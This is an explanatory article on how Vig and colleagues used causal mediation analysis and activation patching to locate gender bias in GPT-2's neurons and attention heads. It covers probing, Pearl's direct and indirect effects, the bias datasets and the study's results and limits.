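# Causal mediation analysis of gender bias and the origins of activation patching

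## Gender bias in language models and the parts of a transformer

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through a variable between them. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They searched GPT-2, a text-predicting model that OpenAI released in 2019, for the internal parts that carry gender bias from the input text to the prediction. To do so, they ran the model on one text while inserting internal values it had computed for another. Researchers now call this operation activation patching, and it has become a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Earlier methods could not settle which of a model's internal values matter.

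### A pronoun after "nurse"

Given a piece of text, called the prompt, a language model such as GPT-2 assigns every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Vig and colleagues, the prompt "The nurse said that" gives "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%. The prompt doesn't specify the nurse's gender, so the model fills it in from associations in its training text. "Nurse" has a stereotypical gender, meaning one that the word suggests only by social association. When the prompt is "The man said that", the probability of "he" rises to 31.5% and that of "she" drops to 2.4%. This isn't bias, because the gender of "man" is factual, or part of the word's meaning.

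Vig and colleagues condensed the two probabilities into one number. They divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the pronoun that fits it:

y = p(he) / p(she) = 3.1 / 22.4 ≈ 0.14

A ratio below 1 means a stereotyped prediction, and Vig and colleagues count a model as unbiased when the ratio is exactly 1. For "The man said that" the ratio is 13.1. The standard of 1 is debatable, since a model that reproduced the real proportion of men among nurses would also score well below it. After "The nurse said that", the two pronouns hold only about a quarter of the probability, and the ratio ignores the rest, which is spread over every other token. The ratio also treats gender as binary, which Vig and colleagues acknowledge and partly address with experiments on the singular "they".

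Such preferences matter when a system has to choose a word. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both men and women. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) reported in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* that Google Translate produced "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse" from Turkish sentences that didn't specify gender.

### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, the dominant design for language models. The mechanistic interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes the transformer as a set of components that read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream.

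At the start the model looks up an embedding for each token: a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2, that stands for the token and its position. This list is the first state of the token's residual stream. A series of layers follows, twelve in the smallest model. Each layer adds to the stream twice, first from an attention module and then from a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If h is the stream before a layer, then

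h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. After any layer, then, the stream equals the embedding plus the sum of everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. That is why an experimenter can single out one contribution and replace it without touching those that came before. The components further on read the altered stream, so the change spreads from there. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the stream before each component reads it. Barez and colleagues treat it as a mere reweighting of the contributions, which is an approximation.)

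After the last layer, the model compares the stream at the final token with a vector for each item in the vocabulary. This gives each item a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The prediction after "The nurse said that" therefore comes from the stream at "that". An MLP works on each token separately and only attention moves information between tokens, so any information about the nurse has to reach "that" through attention.

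An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel, twelve per layer in the smallest GPT-2. Each head multiplies the stream at every token by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and softmax turns the results into attention weights, positive numbers that sum to 1. The head then uses these weights to take a weighted average of the values, multiplies it by a fourth matrix, and adds the product to the stream at the current token.

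Attention weights and head outputs are different places to intervene, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions. Suppose a head at the word "that" puts 0.6 of its weight on the second word, whether that word is "nurse" or "man". Swapping the weights between the two prompts would change nothing. But the value the head fetches from the second word differs between the prompts, so swapping the head's output might flip the pronoun. Attention weights show where a head reads, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that these weights correlate only weakly with causal importance.

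The MLP expands the stream at one token into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the original length. Barez and colleagues say that heads mostly route information, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts.

A neuron is one number in a vector that the model computes for a token. Vig and colleagues use the term for the entries of a layer's representation of a token, while other authors often reserve it for the entries of the longer vector inside the MLP. Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property known as polysemanticity, so a neuron that responds to gender may not represent only gender.

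*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes at length the trade-offs in choosing how finely to divide a model. A model has few enough layers to test them all, but knowing that layer 5 matters explains little. Testing neurons and attention heads allows more specific answers, although a large model has too many neurons to test each one individually.

### Probes and behavioural tests

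Before 2020, much of the work on the insides of language models used probing classifiers. A researcher freezes a trained model, runs it on many sentences, collects the activations (the internal values) at some layer, and trains a second, usually much smaller model to predict a property of the text from them, such as tense or grammatical gender. A linear probe computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the vector of activations, W and b are the numbers that the probe learns, and g turns the score into a prediction. High accuracy on new examples is evidence that the activations contain the property in a form that a simple formula can extract.

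A probe's success at predicting a property from a model's representations is not evidence that the model uses the property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this problem to training the probe separately from the original model, so that the probe's score does not take the original model's task into account. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) makes the same point about grammatical gender.

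In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. Probes still distinguished past from present with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and did about as well as on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word embeddings. In models that started from random embeddings, accuracy was only 60 to 63%.

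A large transformer shows the same gap between where gender can be decoded and where it affects the pronoun. In *pyvene*, a paper introducing the software library of that name, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) gave prompts such as "John walked because" and "Sarah walked because" to Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model chose the right pronoun every time, and a linear probe recovered the gender with 100% accuracy at almost every layer and token. At each layer and token, they then searched for a single direction in the activations along which copying a value from a prompt with a man's name into a prompt with a woman's name would change "she" to "he". They found such directions in far fewer places.

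For example, a probe may find gender in the residual stream at the name's position after the last layer. That information cannot affect the pronoun prediction, because no later component uses it for that prediction.

The contrast in Pythia is probably somewhat weaker than the measured one. The experiment used only 57 names, and a probe with thousands of input numbers could have memorized them individually. Belinkov describes a check for this, devised by John Hewitt and Percy Liang in 2019, which gives the same words random labels and measures how well a probe learns them. The causal search tested one direction in one place at a time, so it could miss gender information that the model uses but stores in several copies.

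In a behavioural test, a researcher writes sentences that isolate an ability or a bias and scores the model's outputs. One such test measures the ratio of the probabilities the model assigns to "he" and "she" after "nurse". The result shows that the model prefers "she", but not whether the preference comes from a few attention heads that retrieve a stereotype from "nurse" or from small contributions across the whole network. Someone who wanted to remove the bias would therefore not know which part of the network to change first.

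### The first interventions on activations

The missing step was to change something inside the model and then look at its output. Several groups ran such experiments in 2018 and 2019. Those working on language mostly studied LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time.

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied subject-verb agreement. They trained probes to read from an LSTM's activations whether the coming verb should be singular or plural. They then paused the network just after the subject, adjusted its activations to move the probe's prediction closer to the correct answer, and let it continue. The share of sentences in which the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. This was good evidence that the probes had found something the network uses, though the method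 was not a practical way to improve the model because it required knowing the correct answer.

Anthony Bau's group, whose Turkish example appears above, tried to change the tense, number or gender of English-to-Spanish translations by setting a few neurons to values typical of the desired form. This worked in up to 67% of cases for tense, 37% for number and 21% for gender. The group suspected that number and gender are spread over more neurons than tense is.

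In *GAN Dissection*, David Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found units in an image generator whose activity correlated with trees in generated pictures of churches. These units might not cause the trees, so the researchers changed the values of sets of units to find out. Setting them to zero removed trees but left the buildings intact, while setting them to a fixed positive value made trees appear.

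In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) set each of an LSTM's 1,300 units to zero in turn and found two that carried agreement over long distances. Zeroing one of these two cut accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy" from 92% to 48%, roughly chance. A linear classifier could still read the subject's number from the remaining units for several words, but those units tracked the most recent noun, a difference from the two long-distance units that a probe alone would have missed.

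Around the time of the GPT-2 study, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used probing to intervene on a model in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed from the model's activations whatever a linear probe could use to detect a property, then checked whether the model's predictions changed.

In all this work the experimenters chose the new values themselves: zero, a constant, a value computed from class averages, a small step along a gradient, or the old vector with a piece removed. A network may never reach such a state on any real sentence, so its reaction may be partly due to how unusual the state is. Mueller and colleagues note that the choice of values significantly affects which components appear influential.

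### One changed word

Because Vig and colleagues studied gender bias, they could take the replacement values from a real sentence. "The nurse said that" and "The man said that" form a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in only one thing. The first is the original prompt, whose prediction one wants to explain, and the second is the counterfactual prompt. When the original prompt contains "doctor", the counterfactual uses "woman" instead. Both prompts in the nurse pair have the same length and grammar, so every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other, and every difference between the runs comes from the changed word.

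The output is just as easy to handle. The experimenter compares two pronouns and gets one number, whereas answers to an open question can differ in many ways. The number rises from 0.14 to 13.1, a large enough change that a component responsible for only a small part of it can be detected. Earlier studies had located gender in particular subspaces of a model's word representations, which gave some reason to expect that such components exist.

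Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes only one word, but it removes the occupation as well as changing the gender, so a component that reacts to the swap may be responding to both.

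## Total, direct and indirect effects

When "man" replaces "nurse" in the prompt, the ratio of "he" to "she" rises from 0.14 to 13.1. Many parts of GPT-2 contribute to that rise, and Vig and colleagues wanted to know how much of it passes through any one part. They used definitions that originated with epidemiologists, who had faced the same problem with exposures and diseases.

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, considered an exposure that affects a disease partly through an intermediate variable. Researchers usually estimated the direct part of the effect by adjusting for the intermediate, which roughly means comparing exposed and unexposed people who have the same value of it. Robins and Greenland showed that this can give a biased answer, and instead defined the direct effect using a hypothetical scenario. In an example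 from *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), the direct effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks is the effect quitting would have if each person's hypertension stayed as it would have been had they kept smoking. Robins and Greenland called this the pure direct effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later adopted the definition under the name natural direct effect.

### The drug and the aspirin

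Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, described a drug that gives some patients a headache. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug is the treatment, recovery is the outcome, and aspirin is the mediator, a variable on a causal path from one to the other. Some invented numbers make the definitions easier to follow:

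| | Recovery without aspirin | Recovery with aspirin | Share who take aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Drug | 50% | 60% | 70% |

The total effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment changes and everything it affects changes with it. If everyone gets the drug, 70% take aspirin and 57% recover (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50%). If nobody gets it, 20% take aspirin and 32% recover (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 30%). The total effect is therefore 25 percentage points. A doctor can use it to judge whether the drug helps patients who go on using aspirin as they do now.

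For the natural direct effect, everyone gets the drug, but each patient takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Recovery is then 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 50% = 52%, which is 20 points above the baseline of 32%. Pearl points out that a manufacturer hoping to stop the drug from causing headaches would want this number, because it predicts how well the drug would work if it no longer led patients to take more aspirin.

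The natural indirect effect is the change in recovery when nobody gets the drug but each patient takes whatever aspirin they would have taken on it. Recovery is then 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 30% = 37%, so the indirect effect is 5 points.

Write Z(1) for the aspirin a patient takes with the drug and Z(0) for the aspirin the same patient takes without it. Write Y(d, z) for the outcome with drug status d and aspirin z, and E for the average over patients. Then

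total effect = E[Y(1, Z(1))] − E[Y(0, Z(0))]

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, Z(0))] − E[Y(0, Z(0))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, Z(1))] − E[Y(0, Z(0))]

The natural direct effect is called "natural" to distinguish it from the controlled direct effect, E[Y(1, z)] − E[Y(0, z)], for which the experimenter gives every patient the same dose z of aspirin. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero for this patient because it holds aspirin at its untreated level of zero, but the controlled direct effect at one tablet is not zero. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because no fixed dose of aspirin can remove the drug's own action on the disease. Before Pearl's paper, the indirect effect had no complete definition of its own for nonlinear models within his framework of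 causal graphs.

Pearl's patient also shows that the direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total. If aspirin alone does nothing for this patient, both are zero, although the drug leads to recovery. In the table they do sum (20 + 5 = 25), because aspirin adds ten points with or without the drug. What holds in every case is

total effect = natural direct effect + (E[Y(1, Z(1))] − E[Y(1, Z(0))])

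where the bracket is the difference that the extra aspirin makes to patients who are on the drug. Some authors give the name "natural indirect effect" to this bracket. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, follow that convention and call Pearl's version the pure indirect effect, so two papers can report different quantities under one name. Here "indirect effect" has Pearl's meaning, which is also the one Vig and colleagues use.

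### From patients to prompts

In the GPT-2 study, a prompt takes the place of the patient. The treatment, which Vig and colleagues call set-gender, changes the original prompt into the counterfactual one. The untreated condition, null, leaves the prompt unchanged. The mediator is a neuron, an attention head or any other part of the network, and the outcome is y, the ratio of the two pronouns' probabilities.

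The conference version of the study, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, compares a neuron to the aspirin. The input influences the output both through the neuron and through other paths that bypass it.

Vig and colleagues did not subtract one outcome from the other as in the formulas above. They divided the difference by the baseline, an alternative that Pearl's paper allows for:

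total effect = (y(counterfactual) − y(original)) / y(original) = y(counterfactual) / y(original) − 1

With the two ratios for the nurse prompt and its counterfactual, this gives

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

Calculating from the pronoun probabilities without rounding the two ratios first gives a slightly different value, 93.8. With either value, the edit makes the ratio more than ninety times as large. Vig and colleagues average these values over a set of prompts.

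The study uses the proportional form because y varies so much between sentences. Across its 17 sentence templates, the ratio of "he" to "she" after "man" ranges from 3.0 to 55.4. But the proportional scale is asymmetric, since multiplying y by ten gives an effect of 9 and dividing it by ten gives an effect of −0.9. A few prompts with very low baselines can therefore dominate an average.

A large total effect is also imperfect evidence of bias, because it partly reflects the model's knowledge that "man" goes with "he". Suppose a model had no stereotype about nurses, so that y was exactly 1 for the original prompt, but had the same y as GPT-2, 13.1, for the prompt with "man". Its total effect would be 13.1 / 1 − 1 = 12.1, all of it due to that knowledge. GPT-2's total effect of 92.6 combines this knowledge, which affects the numerator, with the stereotype, which affects the denominator.

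The distinction between direct and indirect effects serves a different purpose here than in law. Pearl discusses sex discrimination in hiring, where an applicant's sex may affect the decision directly or through qualifications. Courts care about the direct effect, since an employer must show that sex itself did not influence the decision. In GPT-2, an effect that passes through a given neuron is no more or less acceptable than one that bypasses it. The effects help locate the bias, and whether a prediction is unfair depends on the outcome measure.

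### Four runs of the model

To get both effects for one component and one pair of prompts, an experimenter needs four runs:

| Text the model reads | Value of the chosen component | Ratio y | Effect that the run yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | its own | 0.14 | baseline for all three |
| The man said that | its own | 13.1 | total |
| The man said that | copied from the nurse run | depends on the component | direct |
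| The nurse said that | copied from the man run | depends on the component | indirect |

To measure the indirect effect of a neuron in layer 3 at the second word, the experimenter first runs the model on "The man said that" and stores the neuron's value at "man". The experimenter then runs the model on "The nurse said that", replaces the neuron's value at "nurse" with the stored one, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the resulting ratio were 0.21, for example, the indirect effect would be 0.21 / 0.14 − 1 = 0.5. For the direct effect, the experimenter copies the neuron's value from the nurse run into the man run and again divides the resulting ratio by 0.14.

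If the neuron has no influence on the pronouns, the run for the direct effect gives 13.1 again, so the direct effect equals the total effect and the indirect effect is zero. If the whole difference between the prompts passes through the neuron, the run for the direct effect gives 0.14, so the direct effect is zero.

To measure the indirect effect, Vig and colleagues set the mediator, here a neuron, to its new value. The text and every activation that doesn't depend on the neuron stay the same, but the components after it have to recompute their values, or the change would never reach the output. The paper's description of this as "keeping everything else to its original value" is therefore too strong if taken literally.

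"Direct" is also used loosely. The changed word is the second in the prompt and the model predicts the pronoun at the last, so some attention head must carry information from one to the other. Every path from "nurse" to the pronoun therefore runs through other components, and the direct effect for a given neuron includes every path that avoids that neuron.

### Why patients require assumptions

A clinical trial can easily measure the total effect. Researchers assign the drug at random, so the two groups differ systematically only in whether they received it. The natural effects are much harder to measure because they involve an outcome that no patient ever has. Y(0, Z(1)) is the recovery of a patient who did not get the drug but took as much aspirin as they would have taken if given the drug. Researchers could learn that dose only by treating the patient, who would then no longer be untreated.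 Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, in which each person spends one period with the exposure and one without, cannot separate the effects unless researchers add special assumptions.

Statisticians therefore estimate the missing outcome from other patients. In the simplest case Pearl's formula for the indirect effect is

natural indirect effect = Σ E[Y | no drug, z] × (P(z | drug) − P(z | no drug))

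with the sum running over the possible amounts of aspirin z. In the invented table this gives 40 × (0.7 − 0.2) + 30 × (0.3 − 0.8) = 5 points, as before. Every term on the right comes from ordinary data. But the calculation treats untreated people who took aspirin for their own reasons as stand-ins for untreated people given the aspirin that a drug headache would have led them to take. If the two groups differ in some other way that affects recovery, the answer is wrong.

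*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (2024) lists the conditions a mediation analysis must meet to give correct results. There must be no unobserved confounder (common cause) of treatment and mediator, treatment and outcome, or mediator and outcome. The treatment must also not influence any confounder of mediator and outcome, observed or not.

Random assignment of the drug usually satisfies the conditions that involve the treatment. It does not remove confounding between mediator and outcome, as *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* (2020) explains, because nobody assigns the mediator at random. Sicker patients might have more headaches, take more aspirin and recover less often. Aspirin would then look harmful even if it had no effect.

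The condition about confounders that the treatment influences is the most restrictive. Suppose that the drug raises some patients' blood pressure, and that high blood pressure both causes headaches and slows recovery. For the indirect effect, a patient's aspirin use must respond to the blood pressure they would have on the drug, while their recovery responds to the blood pressure they have without it. No patient can have both at once, and measuring blood pressure carefully doesn't help. According to the general result, called the "recanting witness criterion", researchers in most settings cannot recover the average natural effects from data when such a variable exists. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved this in 2005, and *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes it.

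This problem arises in *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* (2026), which divides the benefit of bystander CPR into a part that depends on restarting the circulation and a part that doesn't. Ambulance crews record the heart's rhythm only after compressions have begun, so the compressions may already have changed it. The study therefore presents its rhythm-adjusted results as a conservative lower bound.

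Pearl's derivation also needs an assumption that links what would happen to the same person in two different worlds. *Mediated probabilities of causation* (2025) calls a version of this assumption strong and unenforceable even in a randomized experiment. Naimi and colleagues (2014) reviewed a long technical dispute over how to interpret effects that rest on cross-world comparisons.

### Why a network does not

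None of this prevents a researcher from calculating the effects in GPT-2. The weights are frozen, so the same prompt always gives the same probabilities, and one run doesn't change the model for the next. The researcher can therefore apply every treatment to the same prompt, and can combine the text of one run with the activation from another. This combination produces the outcome that no patient ever has, which is the fourth row of the table of runs. The causal graph is also known, because the network's own computation graph can serve as one, as Mueller and colleagues note.

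The main text of the conference version by Vig and colleagues did not state the assumptions of mediation analysis. In NeurIPS's reviews of the paper (2020), a reviewer objected that the findings might not hold without them. The reviewer named the assumption of no unmeasured confounding between input and mediator or between mediator and output, suspected that residual connections could violate it, and asked for other standard assumptions to appear in the paper. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer considered most of these concerns settled, raised the score and recommended acceptance.

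In the discussion section of the longer version of their study, Vig and colleagues write that causality researchers need their assumptions because observed data include each unit's outcome under only one intervention. With a trained model, Vig and colleagues can observe the outcome for the same sentence under any intervention, which makes the effects relatively simple to compute.

The reviewer was right about the structure of the network. An early layer writes a vector to the residual stream at "nurse". A neuron in a later layer reads that vector, and the stream also carries it past the neuron towards the output. The vector is therefore a common cause of the mediator (the neuron) and the outcome, and the edit to the text changes it, just as the drug changed blood pressure. Vaidvanathan and colleagues observe that the residual stream creates this situation for every mediator in a transformer.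 Someone with only records of ordinary runs could not rely on the standard formulas.

But Vig and colleagues did not have to rely on these assumptions. To measure the indirect effect, they set the neuron to the value it takes given the early layer's output for "man", while the rest of the network used the early layer's output for "nurse". Stored activations make it easy to have the early layer in effect in both states at once, which is impossible for blood pressure. The answer to the reviewer is therefore correct as far as the calculation goes. The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) has since extended the demand for stated assumptions to mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

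### Computing an effect and interpreting it

The indirect effect of a component is exact for one pair of prompts, but an average over many prompts depends on which of the possible sentences were sampled. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) therefore treats the importance scores of components as estimates with a variance. The effect also depends on the chosen alternative. "Man" is an obvious alternative to "nurse", but the choice is much less obvious for a neuron that might encode one of twenty topics, and the NeurIPS reviewer asked what the intervention would be in that case.

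A component can have a large indirect effect without computing the gender itself. Suppose a neuron in an early layer derives gender from the word and an attention head in layer 5 copies it to the last token. Replacing the output of either one can flip the pronoun, even though only the neuron computed the gender. In the limiting case, Vig and colleagues note, replacing every neuron at the changed word gives an indirect effect equal to the total effect by definition. This result doesn't show where in the network the gender is processed.

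Residual connections make the measured effect harder to interpret. They carry information past the overwritten component, and later nonlinear layers combine that information with the component's output. The measured effect can therefore depend on what the rest of the model is doing, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue against automatically treating it as a property of the component alone.

In a study of bias, using "man" as the counterfactual creates a specific problem, because a neuron can have a large indirect effect without contributing to the bias. Suppose a neuron is strongly active for "man" and "father" but zero for every occupation. Copying its value from the man prompt into the nurse prompt could make "he" much more likely, so its indirect effect would be large. But the neuron would not contribute to the model's preference for "she" after "nurse", and setting it to zero would not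 change that preference.

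## The 2020 study of gender bias in neurons and attention heads

Vig and colleagues measured indirect effects in GPT-2 by replacing neuron activations at the word for a profession and, in separate experiments, the attention weights of heads at a pronoun. In both cases, a small share of the components had the same effect as all of them together. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, concentrates on this sparsity. A longer version also covers how the effects of components combine, other measures of bias, and the same experiments on models outside the GPT-2 family.

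### The Professions dataset

Vig and colleagues tested all four sizes of GPT-2, from small, with 117 million parameters (learned numbers), to XL, with about 1.6 billion. They also tested DistilGPT2, an 82-million-parameter model trained to imitate GPT-2. As a control, they used an untrained copy of GPT-2 small with random weights.

Vig and colleagues built the Professions dataset for the neuron experiments. It combines 17 sentence openings, such as "The [profession] said that" and "The [profession] was promoted because", with 169 words to make 2,873 prompts. The words come from a list that Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2016. Crowdworkers had rated each word on two scales from −1 to 1, one for factual gender, as in "actress", and one for stereotypical gender, as in "nurse". Vig and colleagues kept only words that GPT-2 treats as a single token. They left out words with factual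 gender, such as "monk", when they calculated total effects.

The word list has 130 words under male, 29 under female and 10 under neutral. A few of them, such as "dad", "saint" and "teenager", aren't professions.

Every prompt ends just before the pronoun. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the experiment therefore tests only associations with single words. In the reviewer's example, "The nurse cried when he started cooking dinner at home", the crying and the cooking may suggest a woman, as the word "nurse" does. Some of the templates contain verbs such as "cried" and "drove", but the original prompt and its counterfactual always share the verb, so the experiment cannot isolate the verb's effect.

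### Winobias and Winogender

For the attention experiments, Vig and colleagues adapted two test sets for coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. Two groups had independently published one set each in 2018, in papers with the same main title.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Winobias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two people by their occupations and refer to one of them with a pronoun. The 40 occupations and the share of women in each (for example, 90% for nurses and 22% for farmers) come from US labour statistics. A system fails the test if it links pronouns to occupations more accurately when they fit the stereotype. All three systems the group tested failed, by an average of 21.1 points on F1, an accuracy score out of 100. Vig and colleagues used only the Type 1 sentences,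 in which only knowledge of the world shows whom the pronoun refers to, and not the Type 2 sentences, in which the grammar also helps.

Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, created Winogender, which has 120 templates for 60 occupations. Each template mentions one occupation and one other participant, such as a paramedic and a passenger. Crowdworkers checked the finished sentences, and 94.9% of their answers matched the intended answers.

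GPT-2 continues texts rather than resolving pronouns, so Vig and colleagues turned the sentences into prompts that end at the pronoun. One from Winobias is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" makes sense if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. The measure of bias is

y = p(was screaming) / p(was caring)

where the probability of each continuation is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens. The counterfactual prompt has "he" in place of "she". Since the stereotype now points to the farmer, a biased model should give a higher y, and the total effect is again the proportional change in y.

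Vig and colleagues acknowledge that part of that change may occur because the model assigns "was caring" a lower probability after "he" than after "she", regardless of which occupations appear earlier in the sentence.

The study could use only the Winobias and Winogender sentences in which the shared part ends with the pronoun. That left 160 prompts from the development half of Winobias, 130 from the test half and 44 from Winogender, far fewer than in the Professions dataset.

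The datasets also differ in what counts as a stereotype. Winobias assigns an occupation to whichever gender holds more than half the jobs, so editors (52% women) count as female and salespeople (48%) as male. Accountants are 61% women in its statistics, but the Professions list labels "accountant" as male. Winogender has no gender statistics for its participants, and Vig and colleagues assumed that each participant has the opposite stereotype from the occupation in the same sentence. In a sentence about a technician and a customer, for example, the customer counts as stereotypically female.

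*WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) later reported further faults in Winogender. Some paired templates differ before the pronoun, although they should be identical up to that point. Of the 120 templates, 89 use the subject form of the pronoun ("he") and only 4 the object form ("him"). Coreference systems scored about ten F1 points lower on average on a repaired and extended version. Vig and colleagues probably avoided some of the mismatched templates by requiring a shared opening. But Gautam and colleagues found that a system's bias can differ between forms of the same pronoun, such as "him" and "his", so results for "he" and "she" may not extend to the other forms.

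Both test sets cover few situations. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that Winobias uses two genders and a fixed set of 40 occupations. Rudinger and colleagues warn that Winogender can demonstrate bias in a system but cannot prove its absence.

### Total effects

Before looking inside the models, Vig and colleagues measured the total effect of changing the word in the prompt:

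| Model | Parameters | Professions | Winobias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117 million | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| DistilGPT2 | 82 million | 130.9 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 112.3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 115.9 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 96.9 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 225.2 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

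An effect of 0.25 means y rose by 25% on average. The Professions effects are hundreds of times larger because "man" and "woman" almost completely determine the pronoun, whereas "he" and "she" only change the relative probabilities of two continuations.

The random model's effects are close to zero, so the large effects on the Professions dataset come from training. The models also learned to associate "man" with "he" during training.

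On Winobias and Winogender, the effect mostly grows with model size and then levels off. Vig and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce their training text more accurately, including its biases. The Professions dataset shows no clear trend, though the effect is much larger in GPT-2 XL, and one of the NeurIPS reviewers asked why the datasets differ. The trend on Winobias doesn't depend on the choice of scale. When Vig and colleagues rescaled the two probabilities to sum to 1 and took differences instead of ratios, the effect still rose steadily, from 0.045 in DistilGPT2 to 0.205 in GPT-2 XL.

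The effects also depend on factors other than size. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the component searches on the same three datasets and added newer models. On Winogender, replacing the weights of the most influential tenth of heads had an effect of 0.04 in Qwen3-1.7B, about the same as in GPT-2 small, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. The effect was 0.45 in Llama-3.2-1B, which is close in size to Qwen3-1.7B.

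The Winobias and Winogender effects in the table come from filtered data. For each model, Vig and colleagues removed every prompt with a negative total effect, then the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. For GPT-2 small this left 87 of the 160 Winobias prompts. Selecting prompts by their effect inflates the average, and even a model with no bias would show a positive effect, because some prompts would score above zero by chance. When all 160 prompts are included, the effect drops from 0.249 to 0.115 in GPT-2 small and from 0.118 to 0.012 in DistilGPT2. The three largest models still show clearly larger effects than the smaller models without the filter (0.47, 0.43 and 0.66), so the link between model size and effect size on Winobias doesn't depend on the filtering.

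The models' associations moderately resemble people's on the Professions dataset, where the logarithm of the total effect correlates with the crowdworkers' ratings at 0.35 to 0.45, depending on the model. The ratings therefore account for roughly 12 to 20% of the variation. On Winobias and Winogender, the correlation with the difference in stereotype between the two people in the sentence is only 0.17 to 0.26. Vig and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation to the smaller number of prompts or their greater complexity.

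The longer version also splits the Professions effects by stereotype. For GPT-2 small, it lists an effect of 129.4 for female professions and 15.2 for male ones, and Vig and colleagues suggest that society may view women's professions more narrowly. These numbers do not fit the word list, because the overall average of 112.3 is much closer to the female value even though male words outnumber female ones by more than four to one. The same mismatch appears in all five trained models and would largely disappear if the labels "female" and "male" were swapped, so the explanation about women's professions is doubtful.

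### Neurons at the profession word

At the profession word, GPT-2 small has 768 neurons in the embedding and another 768 after each of its twelve layers, almost 10,000 in total. Vig and colleagues copied each neuron's value from the run on "man" or "woman" into the run on the original prompt. Most neurons had little effect on the pronoun, and some shifted it in the opposite direction.

The study used a top-k search to find how many neurons produce the full effect. It tested each neuron alone, ranked the neurons by their indirect effects, and then replaced the k highest-ranked ones together. Testing every k would have taken too long, so it increased k by 96 at a time. Replacing about 4% of the neurons, or roughly 400, had the same effect as replacing all of them. Of the neurons in this smaller set, 57% were in the embedding or the first layer.

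The embedding stands out partly because of how the experiment was designed. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word in the prompt, so it must produce the total effect whatever the model has learned. By the higher layers, attention heads have already copied some of the information about the profession to later words, and replacing neurons at the profession word doesn't change those copies. This alone should tend to make the effect shrink from layer to layer.

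When Vig and colleagues averaged the top 5% of neurons in each layer, the effect dropped after the first layer but rose slightly in the middle layers. The study's design does not explain this rise, which appeared in every trained GPT-2 model but not in the random one. This suggests that training gives the middle layers some role in handling gender.

The count of 400 neurons probably includes some quantities more than once. A neuron here is one entry of the residual stream after a given layer. If an entry has a large effect after one layer and the next layer changes it little, it also has a large effect after the next layer. Vig and colleagues found entries in DistilGPT2 that had large effects across consecutive layers, and this pattern was increasingly unlikely to be coincidence in the higher layers.

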